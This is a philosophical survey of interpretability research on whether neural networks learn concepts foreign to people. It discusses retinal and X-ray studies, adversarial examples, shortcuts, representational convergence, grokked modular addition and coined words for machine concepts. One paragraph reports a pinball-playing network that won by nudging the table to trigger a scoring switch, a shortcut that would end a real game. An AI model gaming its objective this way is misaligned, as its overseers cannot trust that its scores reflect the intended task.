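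A representation may also group cases that no human category puts together. Votsis, in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, recalls that ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, because both wander against the fixed stars, and did not count the Earth. Suppose someone had given them a device that lit up for Jupiter and the Earth and stayed dark for the Sun. They could have recorded everything it did and still found the grouping arbitrary, because they lacked a theory in which planets are bodies that orbit a star. Decoding doesn't solve this problem, because a decoder can show which cases go together without explaining why. A new theory might explain it, but some groupings may reflect only accidents in the training data, in which case there is no theory to find.

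Finally, a model may track a property that human senses do not register, such as a difference in brightness too faint for the eye. Decoding works well for such a property if someone displays it in a visible form, as radio astronomers do when they turn radio signals into pictures. People have a concept of a radio wave without having sensed one. If the cases still seem to have nothing in common once they are visible, the difficulty comes from how the model groups them rather than from the limits of human senses.

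One feature can be hard to read for several of these reasons at once, and researchers often can't tell which until they have dealt with the basis. The strong reading of Humphreys's conclusion is that people will never understand some machine patterns. Size and strange groupings might support that reading, but an unfamiliar basis or a property people cannot sense does not. For size, the limit would be on what one unaided mind can survey. For strange groupings, someone would have to show that no learnable theory could make sense of them.

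### Human and non-human concepts

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, thinks neural networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so the set of human concepts grows over time ("smartphone" was not in it a century ago).

A task rarely dictates which features a network must use to solve it. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use their shapes, which define the two classes, or pleats and laces, which people also use as cues. It could also use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or an accident of the data, such as the background colour. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with few new examples, which would not work if the network had learned only accidents of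 its training data.

A method called testing with concept activation vectors gives direct evidence that people share some of the useful features. Researchers collect images that show a concept and images that do not, find the boundary between the two groups in the network's activations, and take the direction at right angles to it. If moving the activations in that direction changes the network's answers, the concept influences them. With this method, researchers found that one network relied on colours such as red to recognize fire engines and that another associated aprons with women. But a classifier's answer can also change when an image is altered in ways people cannot see, which suggests that the classifier relies partly on features people do not use. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. This is reasonable,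 since human categories serve many purposes besides prediction.

There is more evidence for familiar concepts than for unfamiliar ones, because testing for a concept in this way requires examples of it, and people can't collect examples of a concept they don't have. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the broader concern that studies may keep finding familiar concepts because their methods mostly look for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that a concept in a network may have no natural human description and that researchers have done little to identify such concepts.

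Freiesleben is much more sceptical that single units store concepts. To represent a concept, a part of a model must become active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing that part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. Much of the popular evidence does little to show that units meet either condition. One technique generates the image that most activates a given unit, but three runs on the same unit, with slightly different settings, produced what looked like cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees.

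A more systematic method, network dissection, compares the region of an image where a unit is most active with the region where a person has marked a concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The threshold for saying that a unit detected a concept was 4 percent, which two regions of 100 pixels each reach by sharing only 8 pixels (8/192). The best examples shown scored only about 30 percent. In one network, as many as 37 units counted as detecting "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units lowered the network's performance on the affected class by only about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in one extreme case.

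These numbers are evidence against storage in single units, but they are roughly what one would expect if the concepts were distributed. The two conditions can also apply to a direction across many units, since Freiesleben allows a part of a model to be a combination of smaller parts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) similarly argues that a feature in a language model must function as the concept, not just be describable in human words. For a non-human concept, the second condition is easier to test. A researcher can change a direction and watch the output without knowing what the direction stands for, whereas testing the first condition requires examples of a concept that nobody can yet recognize.

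### Whether the parts stand for anything

A direction could change a network's output in a regular way without standing for anything in the world. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede distinguishes two meanings of "representation" that are easy to confuse. In the functional sense, a pattern of activation is a representation if it has identifiable effects on what the network does, and networks obviously have such representations. In the relational sense, a part of a model represents something if it corresponds to some aspect of the thing modelled. For example, the slope in a simple statistical model might correspond to the effect of a drug dose on blood pressure.

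Duede accepts that a whole network represents its target in the relational sense, because scientists assign meanings to its inputs and outputs, such as a person's height and weight. But Duede doesn't extend this to the network's internal parts, and compares the network to a lattice gas model, which physicists use to simulate a flowing fluid as points that move on a grid in discrete steps. The model reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but it would be a mistake to take the grid for a feature of real water. Duede considers a trained network a highly idealized model too, so reading meanings into its units or layers risks the same mistake.

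In an example from materials science, researchers trained a network to predict the energy involved in forming a compound from its elements, and saw that the first layer grouped the elements by their positions in the periodic table. They took this as a sign that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed from the start that layers have contents of this kind. The objection is a little harsh, since they did observe the grouping, but the grouping meets only the first of Freiesleben's two conditions.

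Duede also considers the reply that the contents are there but too complex for people to grasp, which is close to what Humphreys suggested. If people could not interpret them even in principle, Duede asks, "what reason would we have for believing that they are there at all?" This is a serious problem for the strong reading, because the features that would best support it are the ones for which evidence is hardest to get. It is less serious for the modest reading, because a feature that people cannot interpret now may still leave evidence, such as better predictions that no known feature explains. Scientists have often inferred that something existed before they could say much about it.

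Duede also argues that a unit's content looks arbitrary if representation is distributed. When every unit helps represent everything, retraining the network or adding one example to its training data can change what every unit contributes. The triangle of wheels, feathers and handwriting supports this point about units, but it also shows that content can be stable at the level of directions. Turning all three arrows by 90 degrees changes the reading of both units for every feature, so it would be a mistake to ask what the first unit "really" means. But the arrows are still 120 degrees apart, each dot product is still −0.5, and a readout turned to match recovers the same features.

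But the triangle cannot resolve Duede's main objection. Elhage and colleagues knew what each direction in their small networks stood for because they had generated the features themselves. Nobody has a list of the features for a network trained on scientific data. Duede argues that the burden of proof lies with those who think the network's inner parts represent something, but does not claim to have proved that they represent nothing.

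To meet that burden for an unnamed feature, researchers would have to connect it to something they can measure without the network. Suppose a direction in a tumour classifier matches no category in pathology. If patients whose scans activate it responded differently to a drug, and the network had never received treatment data, that would be a good reason to think the direction tracks something in the tumours, even before anyone could say what it was.

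## Evidence for and against representations foreign to people

The tumour classifier is imaginary, but real networks have found information in medical images that doctors did not know was there. Humphreys's argument depends on the more specific claim that the networks hold this information in a form people cannot grasp.

### Sex in the retina

Eye clinics routinely photograph the fundus, the back of the eye, but ophthalmologists could not tell a patient's sex from these photographs. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks with 22 million weights on photographs from 284,335 patients and averaged the predictions of ten of them. They tested these averaged predictions on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service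 for diabetic eye disease.

The area under the curve (AUC) for sex was 0.97 on both sets. This AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Other predictions were weaker, such as smoking, with an AUC of 0.71.

To find out which parts of the eye mattered, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that produce a heat map of the regions they weight most. Ophthalmologists looked at 100 images per task without knowing what each network was predicting. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the smaller networks were less powerful than the ones that scored 0.97 and may have used different cues. A heat map also shows only location, so a network that relies on the disc could be using its shape, its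 colour or the vessels that cross it.

Later studies did not settle which part of the retina reveals a person's sex. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a classifier on 175,825 UK Biobank photographs. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their classifier reached an AUC of 0.93 and relied on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, while a classifier by Munk and colleagues with an AUC of 0.80 relied on the optic disc. The accuracy of Korot's classifier fell from 86.5 percent to 78.6 percent on photographs from outside UK Biobank, so some of what it had learned was probably specific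 to that collection. Poplin and colleagues drew their test patients from the same two sources as their training patients, and their AUC of 0.97 may be too high for the same reason.

Some of the cues are quite ordinary. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used 42 measurements that people had defined, such as the angles of the main blood vessels, how oval the disc is, and the colour at nine places. They studied photographs of 1,653 healthy right eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima. A weighted sum of the measurements predicted sex with what they call an accuracy of 80.4 percent. In this and their earlier studies, women had more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener colour around the disc than men.

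Yamashita and colleagues compare their 80.4 percent with an accuracy of 97 percent for AI and conclude that their measurements may miss some of the differences between the sexes. The 97 percent is actually Poplin's AUC. The 80.4 percent is probably an AUC too, since Yamashita and colleagues report using AUC to measure accuracy, and *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* gives the matching result for young adults, 77.9 percent, as an AUC. If so, a classifier using cues that people can already name reaches an AUC of about 0.80, where chance is 0.50, and the networks reach 0.97.

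A feature foreign to people could explain the gap between 0.80 and 0.97. But even if both used only the 42 measurements, a weighted sum fitted to 1,653 eyes would probably do worse than a network trained on more than 280,000 patients, because a network can also use combinations of measurements. For example, an oval disc might indicate a woman only when the vessels run at a certain angle. Yamashita and colleagues still describe the features behind the networks' success as elusive, and researchers have since tried to extract the cues and teach them to people.

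### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists cannot read from an X-ray. On X-rays from sources outside the training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. When they tested the obvious explanations, body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diseases gave 0.61. The networks still predicted race after filters had removed so much from the images that people could no longer tell they were X-rays.

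*Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays* (Lotter, 2024) partly explains how a network can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. In two large collections of chest X-rays, the way staff took and processed an image influenced which race the network predicted. If hospitals that serve different populations use different settings, a network can use the effects of those settings to predict race without detecting anything in the body.

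The influence Lotter found may not explain the whole signal, some of which may well come from anatomy. But the result makes the X-ray study weaker evidence for foreign representations than it first seemed, because radiographers already have concepts for exposure and image processing, even though they had not thought to connect them with race.

In both medical cases, the network predicts a category that humans already have, so only the features it uses to make the prediction could be foreign to people.

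### Wrong labels and right answers

A pattern too faint for people to notice, added to a photograph of a panda, can make a network classify the image as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) recounts that researchers at first attributed these errors to quirks of individual networks. That explanation became less plausible when images made to fool one network also fooled others, often into giving the same wrong answer.

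In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the faint patterns carry real information about the classes. They tested this on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a wrong class, changed the image imperceptibly until an existing network assigned it to that class, and replaced the correct label with the wrong one. A person would see cats labelled "deer" and dogs labelled "frog". They then trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

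When the wrong class was chosen at random, the new network classified about 63 percent of normal photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and about 95 percent for normal training. In a harder version, the wrong classes followed a fixed order, so every cat was labeled "deer", every dog "frog", and so on. A network that learned from the visible animal would then call a normal cat a deer and be wrong almost every time. The actual network was right about 44 percent of the time, so it must have learned a good deal from changes that people cannot see.

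Buckner describes another result that supports this explanation. When Ilyas and colleagues removed such features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on normal photographs. Several groups published responses, and Buckner reports that even those who were sceptical at first replicated the findings.

Because the experimenters controlled the labels, this is better evidence than the medical studies provide that networks use features people do not. But some adversarial images are less strange to people than others. Buckner cites a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw images that looked meaningless but that networks had confidently classified. Asked to guess which label a computer would choose, they did much better than chance. Boge replies that the study used only some of the images that fool networks, and that others do not resemble what networks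 label them as.

### Shortcuts

A network can predict something accurately by detecting something else that usually goes with it. Yamashita and colleagues, for example, scored each eye in the Kumejima data from 0, most masculine, to 1, most feminine. Smokers averaged 0.39 and non-smokers 0.57, because 69.5 percent of the men smoked and only 15.1 percent of the women did. Among men, smokers averaged 0.34 and non-smokers 0.36, and among women the averages were 0.65 and 0.64. A network trained on these photographs to detect smokers could do fairly well by detecting men.

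Boge describes a network that beat human players at a video pinball game while hardly using the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table repeatedly so that the ball kept triggering a high-scoring switch. On a real machine, that much nudging would soon end the game.

People may overlook a shortcut for years, but once they find it they can usually describe it in a sentence. Shortcuts therefore make a network's success look more mysterious than it is. They can explain part of the X-ray result and perhaps the drop in Korot's accuracy on new photographs. They do not obviously explain the result with mislabelled images, because the useful patterns there also worked on normal photographs, although those photographs came from the same collection.

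### Artefacts

Buckner thinks the debate about adversarial examples has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise. A feature that helps with prediction cannot be pure noise, but it may still be an artefact introduced by the processing method. For example, a viewer can tell from a lens flare roughly where the light source is and how bright, but no object in the scene has the flare's shape, and a different lens would have produced a different flare.

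His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Suppose an engineer adds up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps from −1 to 1. Next to the jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but hardly lower. Someone who saw only the approximation could use the overshoot to locate the jump precisely, but would be wrong to conclude that the signal reached 1.18.

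If the features in the mislabelled images are like this, a network's success would be no reason to think people lack a concept of something in the world. Buckner suggests three ways to find out. Researchers could work out which design choices produce which features, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to one step of the calculation. They could train very different systems on the same data and see whether the feature appears again. Or they could change the feature and observe the effect. If changing a supposed feature of a protein chain made the protein fold differently, it would be hard to call the feature a mere product of the software.

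Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, did something close to the comparison of different systems. They tested the features that had worked so well for classifiers on networks trained without labels, such as networks trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. The features were largely useless for these networks. This suggests that their usefulness depends heavily on how people train classifiers, which makes the artefact explanation a good deal more likely. The result does not prove that explanation, since a real property might be easy to pick up with one kind of training and not with another.

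Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature because people cannot see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks plain to people may look strikingly patterned to the birds. The pattern depends on the bird's eye, but a biologist who ignored it might never understand how the birds choose their mates.

This builds on a problem from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds examined after that date to be green. Willard Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties. But as Buckner notes, this only explains why human categories work where human ancestors needed them. Those ancestors didn't have to predict how proteins fold, so there is little reason to expect the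 best categories for doing so to seem natural to people. This gives Humphreys's evolutionary premise some support, although it shows only that useful foreign categories are possible.

### Proxies for concepts

Boge accepts that networks detect useful properties but doubts that they have concepts of those properties. He proposes that they instead develop functional concept proxies, which play the same causal role as concepts within a certain range of tasks but not in some tasks outside it.

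Boge illustrates this with a network that generates pictures. Researchers found units in it that corresponded to trees, and when they set those units to zero, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Within that task, the units did what a concept of a tree would do for an artist. But other units in the same kind of network added vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges. Boge holds that concepts belong to a web of other meaningful concepts, and that a person who understood what a bed was would not associate it with smudges. He concludes that the network had learned which pixels tend to occur together.

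Boge finds it far-fetched that networks have concepts alien to people, because tiny changes to inputs can make the networks fail. If a police officer failed to recognize a wanted man who had put on a little make-up, we would question the officer's ability before crediting him with alien concepts.

That comparison seems a little unfair, because the make-up is slight by human standards, which are the standards in dispute. A bird with the extra receptor might find a person just as unperceptive for missing a bold pattern in feathers that look dull to people. Boge's better argument is that even a few random pixels can spoil a network's answer, and it is hard to see what property in the world would be so fragile.

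How much the argument matters for Humphreys depends on the meaning of "concept". Humphreys uses the word broadly, for any representation of a property, so many of Boge's proxies would count as concepts. Boge holds that proxies are enough to cause difficulties for scientists, and that these difficulties are worse than those real concepts would cause, because a system with real concepts could perhaps explain them to people.

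In his examples from physics, networks learned quantities that people already use. Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognize a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They removed the information about the particle's mass by reweighting the data so that every value of the mass was equally common. In one of their two models, this change alone left the network doing no better than chance. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the movement of a pendulum, with all information passing through three units. One unit's activation matched the damping constant in the physicists' equation, another's matched the spring constant, and the third unit was hardly active.

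So a network can find a quantity that people already use, even when no one supplies it. But Boge adds that the researchers spotted the match easily only because they knew which constants to plot the units against.

### Whether capable models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that as neural networks improve, they are moving toward the same representation of the world, even when some have seen only images and others only text. If so, foreign representations might be a temporary problem, limited to weak or badly trained networks.

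They give three reasons. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world. Suppose a model learns to measure the similarity of two events a and b by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

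If thunder and lightning each occur in 10 percent of time slots and occur together in 8 percent, their similarity is log(0.08/0.01), or about 2.1. If every event produces exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events produce the same photograph or the same caption, a model can learn the same number from either the photographs or the captions. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph contains, so the proof does not directly apply to them, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

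One measure of agreement between an image model and a language model compares nearest neighbours in a set of captioned photographs. For each photograph, one list contains the k other photographs that the image model places closest to it, and a second contains the k other captions that the language model places closest to its caption. The score is the share of photographs on the first list whose captions are on the second, averaged over the whole set. If k is 3, and a beagle's neighbours are a terrier, a wolf and a fox in the image model and a terrier, a wolf and a lead in the language model, the beagle's score is 2/3.

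Among 78 image models, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of image models. Similarity was scored as the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models had in common. The highest score between an image model and a language model was about 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01, so the models clearly share something, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

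Several groups tested the hypothesis in 2026 and came to different conclusions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, were concerned that bigger networks might score higher by chance. Some measures compare all the distances in a set at once, and their scores rise this way as a network gets wider. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so a network with more layers has more chances at a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced.

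Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one such overall measure, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. The paper concludes that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in how far apart they represent them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute how much this correction proves. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, they found that it can remove a real trend when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. When they compared fixed layers, the overall measure still rose with the size of the language model, so they regard convergence of the whole structure as an open question. They were also sceptical about *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which measures agreement using a tree that links all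 the items with the shortest total length. About 88 percent of the links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree added little to the simpler measure.

The size of the test set matters even more. In a set of 1,024 photographs, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, and any reasonably good model will find it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and agreement between an image model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. With millions of pictures, the image model could find another car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car.

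When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 percent of the set as neighbours, agreement stayed roughly stable as the set grew. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. Shi and colleagues add that the collapse in agreement is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours out of millions lie much closer than ten out of a thousand. That seems compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, which is about differences at close range.

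It is also unclear whether agreement is still growing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the old trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think this is partly because of the captions. The correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with an image model was 0.46 with short, messy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement. With good captions, image and language models could share more than 30 percent of their neighbours, compared with about half for two models of the same kind.

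Together, these tests support partial convergence on broad categories. They are evidence against the idea that every network divides the world into categories unique to it, but networks may still differ from people in the details, where a scientific discovery would usually be.

### Agreement with people

Even strong convergence among models would not show that they were converging on human concepts. Suppose two models and a person each list the ten things most similar to some photograph. Model A lists items 1 to 10, model B lists items 6 to 15, and the person lists items 11 to 20. Model B shares half its items with model A and half with the person, but model A and the person share none. Two models could even agree perfectly and both be very different from people. Adversarial examples suggest something like this, because an image that causes one network to make an error often causes another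 to make the same error, while people notice nothing unusual.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that even if better models approach an ideal representation of reality, we can expect them to become more like human brains only if brains share that representation. Humphreys would question whether they do, since evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction.

People also chose what to photograph and wrote the text used to train the models in these studies, so a language model can learn human categories from its data whether or not the world itself divides up that way. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence toward human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks and accept that a special-purpose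 system, such as one that predicts protein structures, may find shortcuts of its own. Humphreys's argument is mostly about scientific instruments, many of which are special-purpose systems.

Direct comparisons with people are more informative, and their results are mixed. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and obtained a similar arrangement from how often colours occur together in images. They also cite experiments in which similarity measurements from networks trained on unrelated tasks agreed with people's judgements of which images look alike.

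*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) compared many image models with people's judgments of similarity. In one task, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the researchers checked whether a model's representations would lead to the same choice. Making a model larger had essentially no effect on how well it matched people, but the training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented some human concepts well, such as animals and food, and others poorly, such as objects connected with royalty or sport.

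The problem may not disappear as models improve. In Huh's study, more capable models agreed more with one another, but in Muttenthaler's, larger models did not agree more with people. The studies used different models and measures, so they do not strictly conflict. Together, they suggest that models can become more similar to one another without becoming more similar to people.

### Which kinds of inaccessibility the evidence supports

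The experiments support the four kinds of inaccessibility to very different degrees: an unfamiliar basis, size, strange groupings, and properties that human senses do not detect.

The best evidence is for features that human senses do not register. The mislabelled images depend on changes too faint to see, and the X-ray networks worked on filtered images that people could not interpret. These experiments leave little doubt that networks respond to things in images that people miss, though an invisible feature can still be an artefact or a shortcut.

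The number of cues could plausibly explain why networks outperform ophthalmologists at telling men's retinas from women's. Each cue that Yamashita and colleagues measured is easy to understand, but sorting men from women may require combining many slight differences. If so, an ophthalmologist could understand every cue and still be unable to combine them by eye. However, nobody has shown that combining many simple cues accounts for the rest of the networks' advantage.

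The convergence studies cannot show much about whether models use a basis unfamiliar to people. They compare nearest neighbours, which stay the same when all of a model's activations are rotated together. Two models could therefore get a perfect score of 1 even if no unit in either one matched a human concept. SciNet is a small example of the opposite case, because its units happened to line up with quantities people knew.

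The evidence is weakest for strange groupings, which would most help the strong reading of Humphreys's conclusion. Sex and race are human categories. The features in the mislabelled images are a possible case, but they are doubtful because they did not help networks trained in other ways. Koepke and colleagues found that models group things differently at close range, but anyone can understand both groupings once told that one is by the car's pose and the other by its make. None of these experiments has produced a convincing case, which would be a feature that passed Buckner's tests for artefacts and still made no sense to specialists after someone had made it visible and broken it into parts.

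## First response: expand human representations

People who cannot grasp a machine's representation today may still learn to. They could look for better mathematics to describe what the machine computes, coin words for its concepts, or study examples until they can recognize new ones. Researchers have tried all three on networks that add numbers, answer questions and play chess.

### Addition on a circle

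On a clock, 10 + 4 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way with the numbers 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do these sums. (A transformer is a network that passes information between positions in a sequence, and large language models are transformers too.) They showed it 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers repeatedly and tested it on the rest.

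The network quickly got its training sums right but still failed on new ones, so it had apparently memorized the answers. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call a late jump like this grokking.

The trained network stores each number as a list of 128 values, which look meaningless individually. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to express how each value changes as the number goes from 0 to 112 as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and the later parts of the network relied on five of them.

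A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency together give a position on a circle. The network places each number at an angle on such a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. An ordinary clock, with 30 degrees to the hour, makes a small example. To add 9 and 5, take the angles 270° and 150° and write down the cosine and sine of each:

9: (0, −1)

5: (−0.87, 0.5)

School trigonometry then gives the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

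cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. Here 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

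With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, which would make them hard to tell apart reliably. Using several frequencies widens the gap. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn on the others. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5 if all the circles count equally. An answer one too high scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

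Nanda and colleagues checked that the network works this way. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from its outputs made it do much worse, but deleting everything else reduced its error by 70 percent. They also replaced 433 of its 512 hidden units with short formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the error by only 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged.

The right description also let researchers see gradual learning that test scores had not shown. The circles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to show that researchers can study how a network learns an algorithm as well as which one it learns.

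This is a success for the first response, but a limited one. The network's weights were in an unfamiliar basis, and a change of basis made them readable. But the trigonometry is centuries old, and the researchers knew from the start that the network was doing addition. They learned that an old concept applied in an unexpected place. If a network used a structure that no existing mathematics describes, someone would have to invent the mathematics first, as people once had to invent negative numbers.

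*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the algorithm as completely understandable but notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers extended the idea to other operations, such as reordering a set of objects, by replacing the rotations with more general transformations. Other researchers found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. Some simpler networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than the transformers do. The five circles are therefore one solution that some networks find, and a person who has learned it can't assume that the next network uses it.

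*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still called it challenging to understand fully how transformers do modular addition, especially in theory. This is consistent with the earlier success, because one can identify an algorithm without being able to explain why training produces it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers such an explanation for two-layer networks. It attributes the particular frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network benefit from lucky random initial settings.

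Nanda and colleagues say that analyzing their network, which only adds two numbers, took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that even within modular arithmetic, not every operation has an analytical algorithm to compare the network with, so it uses two statistics instead. One measures how few frequencies dominate the weights, and the other measures whether cosines or sines dominate. These statistics track a network's progress in learning an operation, but a person couldn't learn from them how to carry it out.

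### Words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose giving machine concepts names of their own. They use M for what machines can represent and H for what humans can, as in the reconstruction of Humphreys's argument above, and assume that M contains concepts outside H. Their example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it reflected a general pattern that people still haven't worked out.

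OpenAI researchers found a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues think stretching a familiar word this way encourages people to assume that the unit responds to whatever they mean by sentiment. A new label, such as "sentiment_M", would remind people to look for the differences. A good word also leaves out enough detail to be reusable, whereas a full description of a network's calculations would fit only one case.

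Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any machine concept by combining words they already have, though the description may be long and cumbersome. They argue that people still need short words to think and talk efficiently. For example, someone who had no word for "house" and had to describe one every time could not easily come up with "houseboat".

Hewitt and colleagues concede a lot here to optimists about human understanding. If every machine concept can be described in ordinary words, no concept is permanently out of reach because of its content, and the remaining problem is the length of the description. But they allow for this possibility without arguing for it, and they also accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. Coining a word for the "odd" boards in the Game of Life, for instance, would not help anyone recognize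 one at a glance.

The researchers tested a method that adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. A model stores each word as a list of numbers. They gave the new word its own list, put the word into prompts, and adjusted the list until the prompts produced the answers they wanted. They changed nothing else in the model, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Two of their three tests teach a human concept to a machine. In one, they asked Google's model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen target only about 20 percent of the time, while ten uniformly random guesses would find it 69 percent of the time. A coined word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

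Only the remaining test tries to convey a machine's concept to humans. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the difference between the answers it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, they got one in rich, effusive language. When they asked for one that was extremely not good, Gemma refused to give a recipe. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 on a five-point scale. So people learned something about Gemma's preferences, but they could state it in words they already had.

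Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further and asked the model what the new words meant. They trained a word for each of seven simple properties of an answer, such as being short, flattering or wrong. They then asked Gemma for a description or for synonyms, put these into the prompt in place of the new word, and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. Their score is the share of the gap closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

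(result − normal) / (training examples − normal)

The coined words closed 92 percent of the gap on average, Gemma's longer descriptions of them closed 83 percent, and the first synonym it gave closed only 25 percent.

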